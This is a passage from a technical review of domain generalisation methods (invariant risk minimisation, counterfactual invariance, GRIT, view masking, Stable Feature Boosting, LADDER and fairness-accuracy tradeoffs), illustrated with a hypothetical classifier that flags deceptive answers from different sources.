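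These experiments support matching the penalty to the causes of the data, but the researchers knew the nuisance and had labels for it. Wang and Veitch find indirect support where the nuisance was unknown. Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020) found that methods based on conditional invariance consistently outperformed those based on marginal invariance, which Wang and Veitch attribute to the anti-causal structure of the benchmarks. They offered that explanation after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

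### When invariance makes a classifier robust

Even a representation that depends only on C does not always lead to a robust classifier, but it does in the confounded descendant structure. There, C implies the same class probabilities in every domain, so the best final classifier in the training domains is also the best in a new one.

Wang and Veitch show that, for anti-causal data, an invariant classifier's error can change only because base rates change. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, whatever their source. Its error is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 if 20% of answers are deceptive, and 0.17 if 80% are. Wang and Veitch think that base rates often change little in practice, in which case invariance leads to nearly the best classifier for the new domain. When base rates change a lot, the developer has to adjust for them separately.

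Invariance gives the weakest guarantee for the confounded outcome structure, where marginal invariance is the right constraint. Without further assumptions there is no guarantee, because U affects the class directly and the relation between C and the class can be completely different in each domain. Veitch and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming, among other things, that the effects of C and U on the class add together.

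Counterfactual invariance can also remove class signal that is useful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues imagine enthusiastic reviewers who write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. If enthusiasm is the nuisance, a counterfactually invariant classifier must ignore the extra detail, because the same writer would have left it out if less enthusiastic. Their theorem shows that the best counterfactually invariant classifier may not have the lowest worst-case error. It does if, among other conditions, the features that the nuisance affects add no information about the class once C and the nuisance are known.

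### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) aims at predictive invariance, so in Wang and Veitch's scheme it suits only the confounded descendant structure. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for developers who have several training domains but no description of the nuisance. With Φ as the function that computes the representation, w as the final classifier and R_d as the average loss in domain d, the objective is

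minimise Σ_d R_d(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R_d(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, in every training domain d

The constraint requires a single final classifier to be the best possible one in every training domain. Suppose cows usually stand on grass in pictures from Ireland but often stand in city streets in pictures from India. If the representation includes the background, the best final classifier for Ireland relies on the background more than the best one for India does. The constraint rules out this representation, but a representation that contains only the animal's shape can satisfy it.

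This objective is hard to optimise because each constraint is itself a minimisation problem. The usual substitute, IRMv1, lets Φ output a single score and adds a penalty of strength s:

Σ_d [ R_d(Φ) + s · (∂R_d(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero in a domain if neither enlarging nor shrinking all the scores slightly would reduce the loss there.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the classifier sorts into 0–4 and 5–9. Each image is red or green, and the color correlates with the class. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this task to two bits, the digit group and the color. In one version, the digit group agrees with the class 75% of the time in every domain, while the color agrees 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another. A classifier trained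 the ordinary way predicts from the color, so it is wrong on 90% of inputs in a test domain where the color agrees only 10% of the time. Classifiers trained with IRM or its linear form (the limit of IRMv1 as s grows) predict from the digit group and stay 75% accurate.

A small change to the numbers reverses the ranking. Let the digit agree with the class 90% of the time everywhere, and the color 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. Kamath and colleagues obtained these squared losses, where always predicting 0 gives 0.50:

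| Method | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain, color reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three classifiers are equally accurate because the digit determines which class each one predicts. They differ in how much the color changes their confidence, and the linear form produces a classifier that relies on the color even more than the one from ordinary training.

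The linear form fails because its constraint is too weak. With squared loss and classes coded as +1 and −1, the constraint is a single equation per domain, E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)·Y]. The resulting classifier gives a score of 0.96 when digit and color agree and 0.29 in the digit's direction when they disagree. The correct values are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first domain, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The classifier is therefore slightly overconfident when digit and color agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in each domain's equation. IRM as defined would rule out this classifier because it constrains the two cases separately. Adding more training domains doesn't help if the color agrees with the class more than 72% of the time in each. In a neural network trained on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

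Kamath and colleagues also found the method sensitive to sampling error. With one set of three training domains, the linear form learned to follow the digit, but changing the agreement rates by half a percentage point or less made it predict 0 for every input. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar failure on a version of Colored MNIST, where one implementation of IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing. This is the log loss of always giving each class a probability of one half.

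Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that IRM can fail when there are too few training domains, even if its exact objective is optimized. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the class, and m others have a relation that varies by domain. A linear representation can combine the m varying features with weights chosen so that the same final classifier is best for the combination in every training domain. The m weights must satisfy one equation per domain, so a solution generally exists unless there are more domains than varying features. With 20 hospitals as domains and 100 varying features, for example, one would generally exist. The resulting classifier also has a lower training loss than the one that uses only the fixed features, so IRM selects it.

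For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses only the fixed features on almost all training inputs and all the features on other inputs. Its IRMv1 penalty is nearly zero. In a domain far from the training data, it behaves like a classifier produced by ordinary training, and if the varying correlations reverse there, it is wrong on almost every input. They proved that such a classifier exists and scores well on the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it.

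Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) prove in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* that a representation containing only some of the causes can look invariant on the training domains, then fail when the missing causes shift. To prevent this, they add a second, domain-specific representation and require the two to be independent within each class.

Finally, IRM can fail because the data have the wrong causal structure. Wang and Veitch gave the two-bit problem four training domains with very different base rates. When the class determined the digit, IRMv1 learned to predict the positive class only if the digit and color both indicated it. That rule is right 42.5% of the time in their test domain, where the color is reversed, while following the digit is right 75% of the time. A variant that first reweights the domains to equal base rates followed the digit. When the digit determined the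 class instead, IRMv1 followed the digit and the reweighted variant output 0 for everything. Developers often reweight unbalanced data as routine preparation, but here reweighting helped under one causal structure and hurt under the other.

### Learning what to ignore from pairs

With examples that differ only in the nuisance, a developer doesn't need to know which of the three structures applies. Wang and Veitch prove that if the developer can produce every version of an input that the nuisance could have caused, and requires the representation to be the same for all of them, the result is the best counterfactually invariant classifier under any of the structures. In practice, nobody can list every version of an unknown nuisance, and some changes that look harmless alter the class. For example, changing a bird's color may turn it into another species.

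Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, studied what a developer can learn from a limited number of imperfect pairs. Each pair has the same content but differs in the nuisance, such as one bird against two backgrounds. Their method, Geometric Robustness Invariant Training (GRIT), starts from the representation of an existing model, which it leaves unchanged. For each of k pairs, it takes the difference δ between the two representations, then computes

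S = (1/k) Σ_j δ_j δ_jᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of S are the directions in which the pairs differ most. GRIT deletes the first r of them from every representation and trains a final classifier on what remains. The developer chooses r using validation data.

The pairs need *coverage*, meaning that together they vary along every direction that is unstable across domains. They also need *precision*, varying little along stable directions that carry class signal, so that GRIT does not delete them. A few bad pairs need not ruin the estimate, because GRIT chooses directions by their total variation across all pairs. Suppose the pairs have a variance of 4 along a background direction and 1 along a lighting direction, but careless matching also gives them a variance of 2 along the direction for the bird's shape. Deleting the two directions with the most variance would remove background and shape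 but leave lighting. With better-matched pairs, the variance along shape might fall to 0.5, and deleting two directions would remove background and lighting.

Bai and colleagues prove that if GRIT deletes too few directions and the classifier still uses an unstable one, the classifier will be wrong on almost every input in some possible target domain. Deleting too many can remove class signal. When the number is right, their bound on the extra error grows with the noise in the pairs and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The bound also depends on the unstable direction in which the pairs differ least, so thousands of pairs that differ only in background do little for a classifier that also relies on lighting.

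They used representations from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They built 256 pairs for Colored MNIST by showing the same digit in both colors, and 240 for Waterbirds by placing the same bird on land and water backgrounds. On Colored MNIST, accuracy with the color reversed rose from 17.0% for ordinary training to 67.9% with GRIT. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 52.7% to 70.1%. Penalising differences between the predictions for each pair gave 57.2% on Colored MNIST and 66.8% on Waterbirds. Adding GRIT improved results for all eight training objectives they tried on both data sets, but it helped least where the developer already had better information. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO, which uses group labels to minimise the worst group's error, rose from 79.8% to 81.9% with GRIT.

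The same comparison includes a newer test of IRMv1, which reached 59.9% on Colored MNIST but only 47.8% on Waterbirds, below ordinary training.

UrbanCars, a set of car images, tests coverage directly because two nuisances, the background and another object in the scene, correlate with the type of car. Ordinary training reached 20.4% accuracy on the worst group. GRIT reached 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each. Background pairs alone also reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% when the object's correlation with the class changed, probably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background.

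The conditions were favorable because the researchers knew each nuisance, could edit it out of an image, and chose r and other settings using validation data with group labels or altered colors. On UrbanCars, mixing pair types helped less when the validation data more closely resembled the training data.

The theory also assumes that the signal left after deletion is predictively invariant, but the monitor's content signal is not. A developer could still use GRIT on pairs of answers that differ only in style, but the error bound would not apply to the result.

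### Whether anyone knows the causes

The main objection to the causal view is that developers seldom know the causal structure and cannot always recover it from data. In the two-bit problem with equal base rates, the data are the same whether the digit determines the class or the class determines the digit. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same point about their own model. Not knowing the causal direction is harmless in the two-bit case, because both versions of IRM accept the same representations, as Wang and Veitch show.

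When base rates differ across domains, the choice of causal structure matters, and the data contain some evidence about which structure is right. A developer who already knew that the digit was the stable feature could check which stayed constant across domains, the digit's distribution within each class or the class probabilities given the digit. But training is meant to find the stable feature, and enforcing each constraint can lead to a different candidate.

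Knowing how people collected the data often helps more. For MNLI, writers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label affected the text. If they had labelled existing pairs of sentences, the text would have affected the label, and the data set might have looked much the same. The source of the correlation between the nuisance feature and the label matters too. Veitch and colleagues show that when the text affects the label, marginal invariance is right if the correlation comes from a common cause. If it comes from how someone selected the examples, such as keeping only films with at least 100 reviews, conditional invariance is right instead, provided the correlation is purely spurious.

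Even a developer who identifies the causal structure correctly cannot verify counterfactual invariance from statistics alone. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that a predictor can satisfy the corresponding independence conditions and still be arbitrarily far from counterfactually invariant. The bit in the earlier example hid a passage's language but flipped under translation. Detecting this kind of failure requires altered inputs such as translations, and a developer with enough of them can train on them directly.

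The objection weakens the claim that causal reasoning can pick a method for most real problems, but it does not support marginal invariance as a default. Marginal invariance also assumes a particular structure, and robustness has no general guarantee under that structure. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real changes of domain fit any of their three structures. They also note that no invariance method consistently beats ordinary training on real benchmarks, and they suspect that researchers often apply methods without regard to the structure of the data. Benchmarks alone cannot settle this, because a method with the right constraint can still lose through poor tuning or optimisation.

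## The case for keeping domain-specific signal

If developers seldom know the causes of their data, any rule for deleting features will sometimes delete useful ones, and the final classifier cannot recover what the encoder has removed. Some researchers therefore keep domain-specific features in the representation and try to make the final classifier robust instead, by changing either how it trains or how it adjusts to each new domain.

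### A ceiling on stable features

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) studies segmentation, in which a classifier labels every point of a three-dimensional medical scan, for instance as liver or kidney. The paper calls an input *stable* (X_s) if it implies the same class probabilities in every domain, which is predictive invariance, and *unstable* (X_u) if its relation to the class changes between domains. Brightness is unstable because a tissue that looks bright in one kind of scan can look dark in another.

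Suppose that in every domain the unstable input adds some information about the class to what the stable input already gives. Then, for every domain d,

H_d(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

H is the uncertainty about the class that remains for someone who knows the inputs. No predictor limited to X_s can do better than the right-hand side, however much data it trains on. (Diaz and colleagues also assume that the domain affects only X_u, so base rates are equal everywhere. The monitor for deceptive answers does not meet that condition.)

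The inequality follows almost directly from the assumption that X_u adds information. It doesn't show how a classifier could reach the left-hand side, which requires using the relationship between X_u and the label in domain d. In the usual version of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only the digit's shape is 75% accurate in the test domain, and one that keeps using the color as it did in training is 10% accurate. A classifier that used the reversed color relationship would be 90% accurate. Keeping the color therefore raises accuracy by 15 percentage points if the developer can find out what it means in the new domain, but lowers it by 65 points if the developer wrongly assumes that nothing has changed.

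### View masking

Diaz and colleagues give their network both the brightness of each point and the features produced by anatomix, an existing model trained on synthetic scans. These features change little between types of scanner. A network trained on both inputs in the ordinary way relies on brightness, which predicts the class well in the training data, and makes little use of the anatomix features.

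*View masking* blanks out a random share of the input channels at each training step. In a simplified version, the network sees both kinds of input, only the unstable ones, or only the stable ones, and the training loss is

L = π₁ R(both) + π₂ R(unstable only) + π₃ R(stable only)

Here R is the average loss on each kind of view, and π₁, π₂ and π₃ are how often each kind occurs. A network that ignored the stable features could only guess on the last kind. Diaz and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that training cannot settle on such a network. The proof does not limit how much the network relies on brightness when all features are visible, as they are after deployment, so misleading brightness could still outweigh the stable features.

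They measured results with the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted region matches the true one exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. These are validation scores for three ways of training:

| Change of domain | Stable features only | Both, no masking | Both, 50% masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Brain tumors, new MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
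| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, new phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Without masking, adding the unstable input made the network perform worse than it did with stable features alone in three of the six cases. With half the channels masked, using both inputs worked better than stable features alone in five of the six.

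On the test data, view masking had the highest score in four of six comparisons with other domain generalisation methods. The largest gain was on brain vessels, where it scored 47.8, against 37.6 for the next best method and 24.6 for ordinary training on brightness. On abdominal MRI it scored 46.0, below the 50.3 of a method based on heavy augmentation. With five training patients, it had the highest score on all four data sets tested. Part of the gain over ordinary training must come from anatomix itself, which the other methods did not use, so the table is better evidence for masking than these comparisons are.

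### When it helps to know the domain

View masking gives the network no information about which domain an input comes from. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) ask how much a classifier could gain from this information. They compare the best classifier that uses only the input x with the best one that also uses *metadata* m, such as a description of the domain or a sample of its unlabelled inputs.

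The gain depends on how often the domain changes the best answer. Let γ be the smallest gap, over all inputs and metadata, between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes. Let ε be the chance that two values of the metadata, drawn independently for the same input, call for different predictions. Zhu and colleagues prove that

error without metadata − error with metadata ≥ γε/2

If the monitor's content signal is right only 70% of the time, following it is the best rule for someone who does not know the source. Going by the source instead lowers the error from 0.30 to 0.20, as before. Here γ is 0.26 and ε is 0.47, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.06, and the actual gain is 0.10. With the original 90% signal, the best rule is to follow the signal for both sources, so knowing the source does not reduce the error.

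A dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch, so one classifier can be best in every domain. Zhu and colleagues think this explains why ordinary training is so hard to beat on image benchmarks. On PACS, a set of images in four visual styles, giving the classifier each image's style raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small version of CLIP. With a large version, accuracy was 98.6% either way.

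Adding information about the person who wrote or labeled a text improved accuracy on two tasks where people disagree about labels. On Amazon reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same writer raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% for reviewers absent from training, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. In a data set where annotators rated the sentiment of sentences, adding each annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, a surprisingly large effect for age and upbringing. A detailed profile can single out an individual, which would help much more if the same annotators appeared in the training and test data than if the model were tested on new annotators.

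### Relearning the unstable features without labels

A developer usually has unlabelled inputs from the new domain and can use them to estimate how an unstable feature relates to the class there. On Colored MNIST, shape and color indicate the same class on 70% of images when the color matches the class 90% of the time, but on only 30% when it matches 10% of the time. The developer can measure this agreement without labels from the new domain.

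*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) turned this observation into a method called Stable Feature Boosting. On the training domains, the method splits the representation into a stable part and an unstable part. All domains share one classifier that predicts the class from the stable part, and each domain has its own classifier for the unstable part. The training loss penalises instability in the stable part, for instance with the penalty from invariant risk minimisation, and also penalises dependence between the two parts within a class. The developer then calibrates the stable classifier so that, for example, it is right 75% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.75.

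In a new domain the method works as follows:

1. The stable classifier gives each unlabelled input a probability of belonging to class 1. These probabilities serve as provisional labels, written Ŷ.
2. The developer estimates how accurate the provisional labels are in each class. Let a₁ be the chance that a true member of class 1 receives the label 1, and a₀ the chance that a true member of class 0 receives the label 0. Calibration makes it possible to estimate both without true labels.
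3. A new classifier learns to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features.
4. A correction turns its output into a prediction of the true class:

P(Y = 1 | X_u) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_u) + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

5. The method combines the stable and unstable predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the base rate:

logit P(Y = 1 | X_s, X_u) = logit P(Y = 1 | X_s) + logit P(Y = 1 | X_u) − logit P(Y = 1)

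The correction matters because the provisional labels contain errors. In the Colored MNIST domain where the color is wrong 90% of the time, if both classes are equally common, the stable classifier gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so a₀ and a₁ are both 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among images whose color points to class 1, the average provisional label is 0.40, which makes the color look almost useless. The correction gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, the true probability of class 1 for these images. If a digit's shape and color both point to class 1, the combined odds of class 1 are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, and the combined classifier correctly predicts class 0. Its overall accuracy is 90%, although all its labels came from a classifier with 75% accuracy.

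Both predictions already include the base rate, so the last term of the combining rule stops the classifier from counting it twice. For a role-play answer, the monitor's content signal gives odds of 36 to 1 when it fires. The prior odds are 4 to 1, so if a second signal gives odds of 12 to 1, the combined odds are 36 × 12/4 = 108 to 1. Without the division by 4, they would be 432 to 1.

The derivation assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent within each class, and the correction can fail if they aren't. In an extreme case, where the "unstable" feature is a copy of the digit's shape, the average provisional label would be 0.75 where the copy indicates class 1, and the correction would give (0.75 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 1.5. The method caps this at 1, so it would treat a feature that is wrong a quarter of the time as always right. The method also needs a stable classifier that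 is better than chance. One barely better than chance is enough in theory, but a₀ + a₁ − 1 is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies sampling errors.

The monitor fails a different condition, stability, because its content signal implies a different probability of deception in each source. Before using the signal in a new source, a developer would have to estimate the base rate of deception there and adjust the signal's probabilities.

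In 2023 Eastwood and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent, in test domains:

| Task | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Stable part alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits, independent within each class | 9.9 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| Two bits, dependent within each class | 11.6 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 27.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| PACS, sketches held out | 65.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

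The method did well even on the two-bit task that violates independence. Eastwood and colleagues suggest this may be because the violation was weak in the test domain. On Camelyon17, a medical imaging dataset, all methods performed similarly once tuned.

Stable Feature Boosting did less well in a later comparison. When Diaz and colleagues applied it to their six segmentation tasks in 2026, it scored below view masking on five, even though it adapted to unlabelled test scans and view masking did not. On brain tumors it scored 38.8, against 38.9 for ordinary training. In these tasks, a fixed model computes the stable features from the same scan that supplies the unstable ones, so the two are unlikely to be independent within a class. This may be why the method did poorly.

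### Features that only some domains share

Dividing features into stable and unstable ignores those that are stable across only some domains. Antlers, for example, might help identify a species at every forest site but be useless at sites where the animals have shed them. Requiring invariance across all domains discards a feature that is reliable in only nine out of ten, because each added domain can only shrink the set of conditionally invariant representations. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* instead proposes requiring invariance only within groups of domains that share a predictive pattern.

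Nobody has to specify the groups in advance. A shared encoder feeds six small networks, or *experts*, and a *router* sets each expert's weight for each input. The final representation is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. If the router sends a class from two domains to the same expert, training aligns that class between the domains in that expert's output; the alignment is only weak if the router sends them to different experts. Further loss terms train the router to concentrate the weight on few experts for each input while using all of them across the data set. They also keep the experts' outputs different from one another.

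On four image benchmarks, the method averaged 66.2% accuracy in unseen domains, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training of the same model and 64.2% for an earlier mixture of experts. It took about six times as long to train as the earlier mixture. A version that measures distance with maximum mean discrepancy needs less compute, but it averaged 64.3%, almost the same as the earlier mixture.

Another experiment added domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. On rotated and colored digits, accuracy with CORAL peaked and then fell as the number of domains grew. It fell by 2.58 percentage points with a weak CORAL penalty and 7.91 with the strongest, compared with 1.86 for the mixture of experts. We would expect this pattern because the set of representations shrinks as domains are added. But with a fixed total, adding domains also leaves fewer examples in each, which makes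 estimates of the distance between domains noisier, and a stronger penalty would give that noise more influence.

Tests on PACS with the architecture held constant help separate the causes of the gain. The mixture scored 89.1% with no alignment, 87.1% when it aligned every class across all domains, and 87.0% when it aligned a random subset. Alignment chosen by the router gave 89.0% without the terms that make routing clear and balanced, and 90.9% with them. Global alignment therefore removed something useful. Selective alignment avoided that drop, but without the routing terms it was no better than no alignment.

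### Choosing a rule from a domain's style

The mixture of experts routes each input separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, instead use the overall style of a whole batch of inputs from the new domain to decide which known domains the batch resembles. Their method, LADDER, is for cases where the same content implies different class probabilities in different domains, so no single final classifier is best everywhere.

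LADDER trains two encoders. The content encoder learns to predict the class, while a gradient reversal layer discourages it from encoding domain information. The style encoder learns to identify the domain. LADDER then freezes both encoders and trains a separate final classifier on the content features of each known domain. It also stores each domain's *fingerprint*, the distribution of its style features.

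When a new domain arrives, LADDER computes a fingerprint from its unlabelled inputs and measures the distance d_e to the fingerprint of each known domain e. It keeps the K nearest domains and gives each the weight

w_e = exp(−d_e/τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/τ)

where the sum runs over those K domains and a smaller τ favors the nearest more strongly. With τ = 1 and two domains at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The prediction is the weighted average of the classifiers' scores before their conversion to probabilities. The style features of an individual image never enter a classifier, so the classifier cannot use them as a direct shortcut to the class. The guarantees assume that domains with similar styles have similar rules for predicting the class, and that some known domain lies near the new one.

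Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images, with 62 types of land use and each year as a domain, and on photographs of 182 classes of wildlife from cameras at different locations:

| Method | Satellite accuracy | Wildlife accuracy | Wildlife macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.68 | 42.26 | 11.23 |
| Adaptive risk minimisation | 47.89 | 54.08 | 14.74 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.65 | 44.42 | 4.53 |
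| LADDER, weights chosen per image | 49.98 | 58.00 | 14.40 |
| LADDER | 50.19 | 61.71 | 11.61 |

(Adaptive risk minimisation gives its classifier a learned summary of the new domain. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and counts every species equally.)

On satellite images, equal weights already gave most of the improvement over ordinary training, so the fingerprints contributed little. Jiang and colleagues found that the small advantage over weights chosen per image could be due to chance. On wildlife images, matching locations by style raised accuracy substantially, but macro F1 was lower, which means the gain was mainly on common species. One explanation is that a location's style helps predict which animals live there. The chosen classifiers would then carry over base rates from similar places, which improves predictions for common animals at the expense of rare ones.

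### What ordinary training already encodes

These methods assume that a representation can hold both useful class signal and nuisance features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) supported this assumption. It argued that ordinary training learns the features that define the class well enough, even when the resulting classifier relies on a nuisance. Its method keeps the representation and retrains only the final layer on a small data set in which every combination of class and nuisance is equally common. For Waterbirds, this data set has as many waterbirds on land as on water. The background then no longer predicts the class, so the new final layer is less likely to rely on it.

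In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. More recent results still suggest that the final classifier is a large part of the problem. Bai and colleagues' 2025 Waterbirds tests used CLIP's existing representation. GroupDRO without any deletion did better on the worst group than ordinary training did after nuisance directions were deleted, though GroupDRO needed group labels.

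Language models can be trained to resist known biases, such as treating the word "not" as a sign of contradiction. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that stronger debiasing made the bias easier to extract from the models' representations with a probe. The debiasing methods act on predictions, which can become less biased even as the model represents the bias more clearly. This would be a failure only for a developer who wanted to hide the nuisance feature rather than have the classifier ignore it.

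### The risk of misuse

A classifier that still has access to a nuisance feature can go back to using it. This happened with ordinary training in the two-bit tests, where accuracy fell to about 10%. Deleting the unstable bit would have prevented that drop. Advocates of keeping the signal reply that deletion can also fail, and that the new domain's unlabelled inputs often show whether a feature is still reliable.

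Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out both points in a model that predicts a number:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

Suppose C₁ and C₂ cause the outcome Y, but the developer observes C₂ and not C₁. The developer also observes X, which does not cause Y but carries information about C₁. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. Predicting Y from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5, so using only observed causes loses accuracy. Searching for an invariant set of features can do worse. If the average of C₁ changes between domains, no set of observed features predicts Y in the same way in every domain, and an invariance method may discard them all, as the one Zuo and Wang tested on bicycle-sharing data did.

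Adding noise of variance v to X raises the error of the two-feature predictor to 1.5 + v/4. X becomes harmful when v is greater than 2, because the error then exceeds 2. The noise also raises the variance of X, which the developer can measure without labels.

Zuo and Wang's method chooses which features to use in each domain. It fits one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data, then records each predictor's error in each training domain. A *gate* learns to choose among the predictors from summaries of the unlabelled inputs, such as variances and correlations. In a new domain, the gate might keep a feature if its variance looks normal and drop it if the variance is high. The method improved on fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, although the gains were small in one of them, predicting income from census data. The gate can learn to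 drop a disturbed feature only if that feature was disturbed in some training domain.

Zuo and Wang also prove that unlabelled data cannot always show whether to keep X. Suppose the variance of X rises by 4. If the rise comes from extra noise in X itself, the predictor with X has an error of 2.5 and the one without it has an error of 2, so the developer should drop X. If the hidden cause C₁ has become more variable instead, the errors are 2.5 with X and 6 without it, so the developer should keep X. When the variables are normally distributed, C₂ and X have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no gate could distinguish the two cases. The developer would need some labelled examples from the new domain, or prior knowledge of which change is more likely.

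## When the domain is informative about the class

Because 80% of role-play answers but only 20% of factual ones are deceptive, even a perfectly accurate monitor's verdicts would carry information about an answer's source. Marginal invariance rules this out, so a monitor that satisfies it must make some errors. The minimum error depends only on the base rates, so a better encoder cannot reduce it.

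### The least error that marginal invariance allows

Suppose the representation Z has the same distribution in both sources. The final classifier sees only Z, so it labels the same share of answers deceptive in each source. Call this share q. If the monitor flags 500 of 1,000 role-play answers when 800 are deceptive, it must miss at least 300. In general, its error is at least |0.8 − q| on role-play answers and at least |0.2 − q| on factual ones, so

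role-play error + factual error ≥ |0.8 − q| + |0.2 − q| ≥ 0.6

The sum is at least 0.6 for every q. If the sources are equally common, the average error is therefore at least 30%, whereas a monitor that followed the content signal would be wrong only 10% of the time.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general version for two groups of people. If a classifier makes positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, the groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that difference. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts equal positive rates with equal error rates, which a perfect classifier satisfies whatever the base rates are.

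The monitor could reach the limit of 0.6 if its encoder could identify the class and source of every answer. The encoder would then replace each answer with one of three codes:

| Code | Role-play answers | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 deceptive | 200 deceptive |
| B | 600 deceptive | 600 honest |
| C | 200 honest | 200 honest |

Each code is equally common in both sources, so Z carries no information about the source. Codes A and C identify the class with certainty. But code B covers both deceptive role-play answers and honest factual ones, so giving them all the same label misclassifies 600 of the 1,200. The error rate over all 2,000 answers is therefore 30%.

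This encoder has to detect the source in order to hide it. Given only the content signal and the source, its best option would be to turn the signal off for 240 of the role-play answers on which it fires, and on for 240 of the factual answers on which it doesn't. The signal would then fire on half the answers in each source, and predictions based on it would be wrong about 33% of the time. Without access to the source, the encoder would have to discard the content signal, which would raise the average error to 50%.

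Pooled accuracy can look much better when one source is rare. If only 5% of answers came from role-play, a monitor with q = 0.2 could be right about every factual answer and have an overall error of 3%. But it would miss at least 600 of every 800 deceptive role-play answers, and a developer who looked only at pooled accuracy would not notice.

### When the representation hides only part of the domain

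Training seldom achieves exact invariance. Zhao and Gordon show that if the rates of positive verdicts differ by g between the groups, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in base rates minus g. For the content signal, g is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, so the bound is 0.12, and the actual sum is 0.20. Halving the gap to 0.24 would raise the bound to 0.36, so even partial invariance substantially increases the error of an accurate classifier.

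In 2019 they tested this on data from the 1994 US census, where the task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. An adversarial term discouraged the representation from revealing gender. In these data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned that much.

| Weight of the adversarial term | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in positive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 |
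| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Zhao and Gordon consider these results consistent with their theory, since the errors rise as the gap shrinks. But the bound can't exceed 0.197 here, and the ordinary classifier's errors already summed to 0.275. An adversarial weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.020 to that sum. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 but barely changed the gap, so the bound does not explain the additional error. The stronger adversarial term may have interfered with learning the task. A difference in base rates guarantees a large loss of accuracy only when the classifier would otherwise be accurate.

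### The theorem with Jensen-Shannon distances

Zhao and colleagues proved a related bound for domain adaptation in 2019. It uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

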